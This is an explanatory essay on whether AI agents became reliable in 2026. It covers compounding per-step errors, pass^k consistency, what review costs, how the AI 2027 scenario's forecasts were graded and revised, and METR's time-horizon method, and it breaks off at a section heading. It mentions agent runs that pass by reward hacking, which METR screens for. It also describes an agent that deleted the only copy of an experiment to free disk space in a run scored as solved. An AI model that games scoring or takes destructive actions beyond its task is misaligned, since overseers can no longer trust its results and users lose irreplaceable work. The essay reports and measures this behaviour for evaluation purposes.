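# Unreliable and reliable AI agents: the shift forecast for 2026 and the evidence that would show it

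## What separates a reliable agent from an unreliable one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write software, and they can hand over more work if nobody has to check it afterwards. A reliable agent can be left alone with a long task, whereas an unreliable one often succeeds but still needs a person to check its work. Readers of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, took it to assume that agents would become reliable during 2025 and 2026.

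*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's operation as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. A language model by itself only produces text from text, so ordinary software has to run the loop. This software turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results as new input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, calls the tools and this connecting code "scaffolding", and a particular build of it is a scaffold. The same model works better with some scaffolds than with others, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together.

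A long-horizon task is a single piece of work that takes a skilled person hours or more and cannot be split into independent parts. Moving a company's accounts to a new program is one example, because a wrong choice in the first hour affects everything after it. Answering two hundred unrelated emails also fills a working day, but it is two hundred short tasks, since a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines long-horizon tasks by this dependence more than by the number of steps. The paper notes that an agent's step count is a poor measure of length, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. Researchers often measure length by how long a human expert takes. The time horizon, a widely used score, is the task length, measured this way, at which an agent has a stated chance of success.

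Most tests report an agent's success rate, which is the share of attempts in which it completes its task, averaged over a set of tasks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an engineering standard that defines reliability differently, as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A pump's reliability is therefore stated for a certain number of hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents and divides it into consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure and limits on the damage a failure does.

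### Why length punishes small error rates

Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step must be right, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent must get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means making roughly a tenth as many errors per step.

For a task of *n* steps and a per-step success rate *p*, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the length of task *H* that an agent can complete with probability *s*:

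*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.01% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. In the table, an agent that can complete 69 steps half the time can complete only 10 if it has to succeed nine times in ten. The length of task an agent can sometimes finish is therefore a poor guide to the length people should trust it with.

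### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that get repaired

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever came before, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, but neither holds for real agents.

Researchers tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a dictionary of words and numbers and had to look up one word per turn and add its value to a running total. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further. Larger models showed the same weakness, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not.

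In longer and messier work, mistakes still come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs, most with every step labeled correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use (here, tasks in a command-line terminal). After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that gap may arise because hard tasks produce many errors regardless of earlier mistakes, a caution Wang and colleagues raise about this kind of observational data.

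An agent is more reliable if it can repair its own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, catalogued 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks and found that the agents fixed 725 of them themselves, often within a few steps. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. The two studies count different things. Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired once the immediate problem is gone, for example when an agent notices that it typed an airport code into the address bar and goes back. Rahman and colleagues count only mistakes that lead away from any solution, and they count a run as recovered only if the agent completes the task.

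The most important factor seems to be whether an agent's surroundings reveal its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their own first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of cases, because a failing test or an error message exposed the fault. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks, because they got little feedback on whether a fix had worked. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines office-style workflows of more than 60 steps, where mistaken decisions set off no warning and took a median of 17 steps to surface. When strong models took over their own failed runs partway through, without hints, GPT 5.5 rescued 21.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. The test included only runs that had already gone wrong, so the cases were hard by design.

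Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much repair could help. At any moment, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. They assume a 3% chance per step that an error enters and a 5% chance per step that a contaminated run fails for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of repairing the contamination, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the model shows that an agent can become far more dependable over long tasks while making just as many mistakes.

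Task length also matters more in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave credit for partial completion. Across that range, average scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

### Two agents that both average 80%

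A success rate doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. Two measures of repeated attempts help show this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1. As *k* increases, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

Two agents can have the same 80% success rate but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The steady agent's pass^8, the share of tasks it solves on all eight attempts, is still 80%, while the erratic agent's is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

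A user can delegate to the steady agent because it fails on the same kinds of task each time. Once the user learns that it handles refunds but botches currency conversions, for example, they can send the conversions to a person and stop checking the refunds. The erratic agent may fail today at a task it completed last week, so the user has to check every result equally carefully. The steady agent's advantage depends on the user being able to recognise in advance which tasks it will fail. If each task is new and the failures follow no visible pattern, the steady agent is as risky to use as the erratic one.

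When results can be checked easily and reliably, the erratic agent is the better choice. Its pass@8 is above 99.99%, so a user who can run it eight times and keep a result that passes the check will almost always get a good one. The steady agent will fail the same fifth of tasks however often it tries. Programmers have long used pass@k because automated tests can pick out the working program. Rahman and colleagues got part of this benefit with an imperfect check. They trained a small model to judge runs, and using it to choose among several candidates raised success on one set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

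Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring consistency separately becomes redundant as agents improve, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for a perfect agent but answer that current agents are far from perfect. Even the erratic agent would reach a pass^8 of about 92% if its success rate rose to 99%, so the objection has some force at success rates near 100% but little at 80%.

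*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts, along with a test of customer service. The agent had to follow a shop's or an airline's written rules and change its database correctly while talking to a customer played by another language model. The customer wanted the same thing on each repeat but phrased it differently. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

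That result is now of historical interest, but it shows why pass^k can't be calculated by raising an average success rate to a power. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had got the same outcome on every attempt at a given task, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual figure lies between the two, so GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and was erratic on others. Khanal and colleagues tested the calculation on their own data and found that it failed systematically.

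### What checking costs

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how much effort it takes to detect its failures. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and half an hour of review catches any failure, after which the person does the work by hand. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time then uses an average of 1.3 hours of human time per task (the half hour of review, plus four hours one time in five). Although it fails often, the agent saves about two thirds of the labour.

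If nobody reviews the work and each uncaught failure takes 50 hours to fix, the same agent takes up an average of 10 hours per task, far worse than having no agent. Leaving it unattended beats reviewing its work only if its failure rate is below about 1.1%, or about 0.1% if an uncaught failure takes 500 hours to fix. The reliability an agent needs to work unattended depends on how long its failures take to fix, so an agent that is ready for one job can fail ten times too often for another.

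Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between tools that assist and systems that act alone. They observe that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reads each suggestion before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous ...".

The calculations above overstate the benefit of supervision because they assume that review catches every error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone misses many of the errors agents make, and that some of their actions have caused harm or can't be undone by the time anyone looks. In support of this, Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. In one run that the test scored as solved,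 an agent short of disk space had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A reviewer would have had to read the whole run to find that, and on a long task that can take up much of the time the agent saved.

### Two meanings of "transition"

A forecast that agents will become reliable by some year can mean that a steady trend will cross a chosen threshold, such as 90% success on tasks that take a person four hours. Nothing in the trend determines the threshold, and raising it to 99% would make the forecast date later. The forecast can also mean that, within a few months, agents will become trustworthy for kinds of work that nobody could safely leave to them before. A sudden improvement in their ability to catch their own mistakes might cause such a change, in which case pass^k and the rate of repair would both jump above their previous trends at the same time.

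Steady progress can look abrupt to users. Raising per-step success from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task an agent can finish half the time. Decisions about supervision can change even more suddenly. With the costs in the example above, an employer should review every task when the agent fails 1.2% of the time and none when it fails 1.0%. Many employers with similar costs could stop checking at about the same time after only a slight improvement in the agents, so a rapid move to unattended use would not by itself show that the agents had changed abruptly.

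## Forecasts that placed the change in 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which the AI systems of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, overtake people at every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a co-author, is a successful competitive forecaster. Most of the scenario's numerical predictions are in its footnotes.

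For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its authors trusted this part more than the part set in 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development and those trends change. In November 2025 they added a note to correct a common misreading. The year 2027 had been their single most likely date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across all intellectual work), but their median dates were somewhat later, so the scenario runs faster than their median forecast.

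### Agents in the scenario, from 2025 to the end of 2026

In mid-2025, companies in the story advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a meal or add up a month's spending. These agents are "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and few people use them regularly. Coding agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat, make large changes to programs and sometimes save their users days of work.

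The assistants ask for confirmation before they buy anything. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that most people will at first refuse to let an agent spend money unsupervised. They expect small purchases without approval to become normal over "the next few years", as agents grow more reliable and earn trust. This is the scenario's most direct prediction about unattended use. It describes a slow change that begins with purchases where a failure loses little money, which are also the ones where checking would be least worth the effort.

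In the scenario, in early 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which is "more capable and reliable" than the model before it. The company also uses Agent-1 internally, which makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. Better algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and extra computing power for the rest, so overall progress is about 25% faster.

Yet Agent-1 is bad at even simple long-horizon tasks, such as beating a video game it has never played. OpenBrain's customers get round this by splitting a day's work into smaller pieces, which is usually possible. *AI 2027* compares Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". A footnote predicts that Agent-1 will score 80% on a test of basic computer use, level with a skilled non-expert. It also predicts that Agent-1 will match top professionals on hacking tasks that take a human team four hours, and on well-defined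 AI engineering tasks that take an expert eight hours.

In the scenario "AI 2027", AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches by late 2026, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. People who can manage teams of AIs and control the quality of their work earn a great deal. In January 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain is still paying people to record themselves solving long-horizon tasks, so that it can train its next model on the recordings.

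In the scenario, agents become more reliable in 2026, but people still split up the work and check the results. The scenario's prose doesn't show anyone giving an agent a long task that year and leaving it unsupervised. The scenario places the larger change in 2027, when AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans.

### The step that a reader found missing

In the online discussion after publication, one reader asked what had changed between the two years. Agent-1 sounded to them like a marginal improvement on existing models, yet in the story AI companies triple their revenue and research speeds up by 50%. The reader guessed that agents must have become reliable sometime in 2025 or 2026, and complained that the story covered this too quickly.

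The scenario's prose for those years doesn't use "unreliable agents" and "reliable agents" as labels, so the labels probably come from the charts in its margins. Another reader cited a count of 50,000 reliable agents thinking at fifteen times human speed in September 2026, which isn't in the prose either.

Someone who knew the forecast well replied that by about April 2026, agents might have a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on well-contained benchmark tasks, and perhaps a quarter to half of that on messier ones. That would be enough to automate much of the coding in an AI company, along with odd jobs such as running experiments. The respondent thought a 50% speed-up was somewhat high but not crazy, and guessed 25% instead. They were more doubtful about the scenario's starting point, a 13% speed-up in April 2025, and put the true figure nearer 5%.

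This account doesn't depend on a jump in reliability. If the horizon is the usual 50% one, an agent with a horizon of 8 to 16 hours fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. Under the constant-error formula, the same agent would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of about 1.2 to 2.4 hours, and on messier work that length would drop to roughly 20 minutes to an hour. An AI company can still gain a lot from such an agent because its engineers can check the code with little effort, but a business that wants its bookkeeping done unattended can't rely on such checks.

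Programmers in the same discussion disputed the starting point for a different reason. One said agents in spring 2025 were useless on real projects and that nobody they knew used them for more than completing lines of code and searching. Another argued that most software work depends on knowing a large body of existing code and how the business operates, whereas the impressive demonstrations were small projects that required neither. If they were right, agents could improve quickly on self-contained tasks without getting much closer to doing an ordinary programmer's job.

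### How the dated claims turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In a note added in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%.

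The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software. In the scenario, the best agents' score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. By the end of the year the top score was still only 81%, while respondents to a 2025 survey had predicted 88%.

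The scenario also predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025. OpenAI's Operator had scored 38%, and a typical skilled non-expert scores about 70%. In their written review, the authors give no OSWorld result. They confirm the accompanying prediction that computer-using agents would struggle to find many users, and cite OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as an example of what they had in mind.

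Models reached the horizon of 8 to 16 hours roughly on time. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reported in early July that the best models often completed software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, no longer had tasks hard enough to give a more precise estimate. Wiblin put the recent doubling time at four months. Counting back three months at that rate gives about 7 to 14 hours in April, close to the reply's figure.

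The record for METR's 80% horizon is more complicated, because the graph of it that the AI Futures Project published alongside the scenario contained an error. Progress by early 2026 was 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by the curve that the group's April 2025 model should have produced. The corrected curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while a newer model, adjusted to follow the scenario's dates, reaches about a year. Because these horizons differ so much, the scenario's dates alone don't show how dependable its agents were supposed to be.

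The 50% speed-up in algorithmic progress came later than forecast. In February 2026 the forecasters judged that AI's contribution at the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for the start of their story. The evidence at the time was contradictory. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Technical staff at Anthropic, surveyed later, gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if it did, research would speed up by much less, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers.

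The estimates had changed considerably by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a new report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

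The 1.7 speed-up covers all progress, whereas the scenario's 50% covers only algorithms. If algorithms provide half of progress and AI speeds up nothing else, they would have to improve at 2.4 times their normal rate to produce an overall 1.7. In the scenario, the latest Agent-1 doubles the rate and Agent-2 triples it in January 2027, so 2.4 is slightly ahead of schedule. One version of the November forecast assumes an overall speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, close to the 1.25 that the scenario implies for early 2026. On these figures, the prediction came true a few months late and progress then moved ahead of the scenario, although the 1.7 rests on a judgement about a single company.

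The February review says little about reliability itself. It calls its authors' description of unreliable agents in 2025 "broadly accurate" and says coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than they expected. The review scored test results, revenue, company valuations, computing power and research speed. None of the scored quantities measures how consistent agents are between runs or how often their work needs correcting, and only the 80% horizon comes close to measuring reliability. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether agents became dependable on schedule.

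*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the rise may reflect a change in method, since the AI Futures Project had dropped the mid-2025 test predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, from the calculation. The update also called the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", "very on-point", but judged the next chapter, in which China's government takes control of its AI industry, to be more of a miss.

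### Slower forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, began 2025 thinking progress might be very fast. Companies were putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Greenblatt thought this could plausibly bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by the summer. In Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt concluded that this had not happened.

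Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. But the data also fitted a single bump when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by growth at close to the old rate. The large increases in training had produced no large jumps. Greenblatt therefore expected a doubling about every 170 days, which would bring the 50% horizon to two weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate, the 80% horizon would take four years to reach one month. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%.

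Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether each doubling of the horizon would come faster than the last, as it might if the skills needed for a month's work also suffice for a year's. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that this effect would double the pace of progress before the 80% horizon reached a month, and reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%. They also disagreed about what would happen after that point. Greenblatt thought full automation of research engineering would probably take about two more years, because success on month-long benchmark tasks isn't the same as doing the job.

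Greenblatt was too cautious about the early part of the forecast period. If two weeks means 80 working hours, a doubling every 170 days implies a 50% horizon of eight to nine hours in early July 2026. The 12 to 24 hours that Wiblin reported for that date put agents three to eight months ahead of Greenblatt's trend. The other part of the argument, about the gap between benchmark success and real jobs, doesn't depend on how fast the horizon doubles.

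Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, was much more pessimistic about agents in October 2025. As Wiblin recounts, Karpathy called them slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. Interviews from that period contained several versions of the argument that AI wouldn't be able to do significant jobs until it was a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning as it worked, or had some other major new design feature.

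The first of these arguments concerns the effort needed to remove the last errors. Becoming a hundred times more reliable means, for example, going from one failure in ten to one in a thousand. If every tenfold reduction takes as much effort as the one before, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is still far from dependable, even though only ten percentage points remain. However, users start to benefit well before an agent is dependable, because each reduction in errors lets those who are willing to check the results give it longer tasks.

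Two months later Karpathy had changed his position because of a new generation of coding agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 running in the company's coding tool, Claude Code. He wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer". By Wiblin's account, tens of thousands of programmers reported during December that they could leave Claude Code working on significant projects. Some posted games and applications that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short instruction.

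Of all the events in this period, those of December 2025 look most like the sudden change that AI 2027's reader had assumed. Yet Wiblin found no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. The best available explanation was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had gradually made mistakes at each step rarer, until delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it and programmers abruptly changed what they delegated. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, supports this explanation. Its rate of improvement rose two- or threefold in September 2024, when models that reason before answering arrived, but did not change comparably at the end of 2025.

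Karpathy's reversal was also narrower than the original claim. The programmers were praising agents for software work with clear instructions and quick feedback, the kind of work AI companies have concentrated their training on. Wiblin notes that less tidy work could lag years behind. Even within software, agents' success on long tasks remained uncertain. METR's rule of thumb is that when agents succeed on half of their attempts at tasks of a given length, they always complete about a third of those tasks, never complete another third, and sometimes complete the rest, so retrying helps only with that last group.

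*In 2026, AI systems will be less reliable than forecasted*, an opinion piece published in the Malaysian newspaper The Star on 31 December 2025, predicted that agents would fill corporate presentations in 2026 but be "far less impressive in practice". By then many programmers were already reporting that coding agents were impressive in practice, though a reader who had tried an agent on other office work could reasonably have agreed with the prediction.

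Forecasters in this period underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events up to October 2026. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd also judged his own March 2025 estimates for the end of 2026 too slow. AI 2027 was also among the few forecasts that were too fast, since actual progress ran at 65% to 90% of the pace it predicted for most of the period.

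### How the scenario's authors moved their dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. They mainly concern the "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. That choice wouldn't make sense if the company still needed the engineers to catch the AI's mistakes, so the AI would have to be quite reliable. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median forecast for a similar but slightly more demanding milestone was 2030, while the group's model produced December 2028.

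| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came after the surge in coding agents. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the revision. METR's revised set of tasks had shown a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The group also gave some weight to demand. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion.

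One of the changes was a judgment rather than a measurement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because he found Opus 4.6 impressive. With a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half.

By August the authors had become uneasy about using horizons for this purpose. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

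months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier because the full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development and the final forecast includes other evidence.

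The forecast date is very sensitive to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030 for the automated coder, while an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

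The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. But the AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that the first figure is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean for a different model. The staff were also estimating their own productivity, and the authors suspected that they overestimated it. Kokotajlo allowed for this by choosing a longer doubling time, partly in deference to colleagues who thought that progress felt slower. The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue and found that all three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs for each method.

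Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August revision, suggested that agents might gain technical skill faster than they gain sound judgement about what is true, or faster than developers can get them to do what people want. Uplift would then rise quickly for a time and slow down once these reliability problems became the limit. Halstead's median forecast for the automated coder was January 2029, with a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

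The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress surprised Lifland and colleagues. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone comes after the automated coder and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

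They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, put the milestone in the second half of 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated pointed to late 2027, and staff estimates of their own speed-up pointed to mid-2028. These extrapolations are less independent than they look, because much of the data comes from Anthropic. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They couldn't yet explain why their earlier model had failed.

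Their evidence also concerns the speed of research, which can increase a lot while agents still need supervision. In the scenario, the scatterbrained Agent-1 is the first agent to make algorithmic progress 50% faster.

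## METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete

Most of these forecasts rest on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to express benchmark results in terms of what humans can do. METR has since published horizons for most leading models, and people now usually cite its chart of horizons against release dates as evidence that agents are improving exponentially.

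### From timed experts to a curve

METR takes its tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems; HCAST, a broader set; and a collection of short software tasks. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

METR first finds out how long a task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which suits times that differ by multiples. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a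 task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed when checking the task for faults.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, so that a badly designed tool doesn't lower the model's score. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a separate, larger set, about a thousand in all, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process.

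Some runs pass by reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. METR looks for these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores if needed. They also check whether the model had a large enough budget. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but with repairs and reviews the process takes at least one or two weeks.

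The last step turns all these passes and failures into a single number. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near certainty on very short tasks to almost no chance on very long ones, and METR fits it against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

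chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the chance is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula the other way round, for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*p* horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracket equals one quarter. An agent with a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but a different β changes the ratio a great deal. The agents in this table are invented, and all have a 50% horizon of four hours:

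| β | 80% horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 94% | 6% |

All three agents would have the same 50% horizon, but an employer with many one-hour jobs would much prefer the agent in the bottom row, which fails at one in seventeen of them, to the agent in the top row, which fails at one in three.

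METR estimates its margin of error by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its task families, then from the tasks within each family, and then from the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to that sample and repeats the process many times to see how much the horizon varies. Most of the width of the resulting interval comes from the choice of tasks, so when two models have attempted the same tasks, their intervals can overlap widely even if one is clearly better.

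### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can write a program in one go rather than piece by piece, and partly because they have less to look up. An agent could also run for two days on a task far below its horizon if it kept repeating the same steps without making progress.

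An agent's time horizon depends on the type of work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon on programming tasks can't do half of all the work that takes people two hours. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can do two-hour programming tasks might only manage tasks that take people a minute or two in some other job.

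METR also compares agents with newcomers. Its tasks need no knowledge of a particular company or program, and it likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who already knows a project might need 20 minutes for a repair that takes a freelancer two hours. Measured against that engineer, the same agent would have a much shorter horizon. This is relevant to the complaint by programmers who discussed AI 2027 that impressive demonstrations avoided large bodies of existing code.

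METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of them are extremely unrealistic, and that even the 80% horizons encourage too much confidence. It cites limits that METR's researchers had listed themselves. For example, automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments, and the tasks involve no other agents.

METR accepts much of this. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* added that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, which has models repair open-source software. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback or better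 prompting. Still, the horizon counts code as successful if it passes the tests, and a user who wants to merge an agent's code without reading it needs code that maintainers would accept.

The horizon also doesn't directly measure consistency. GPT-5 illustrates METR's rule of thumb about thirds. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed roughly half of all its runs, but it passed every run on only about a third of the tasks. Each task had six runs, so its pass^6 on this group was about one third. Pass^6 could be calculated for every model from METR's data, and it would be more informative about reliability than the horizon is.

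### How the horizon grew up to May 2026

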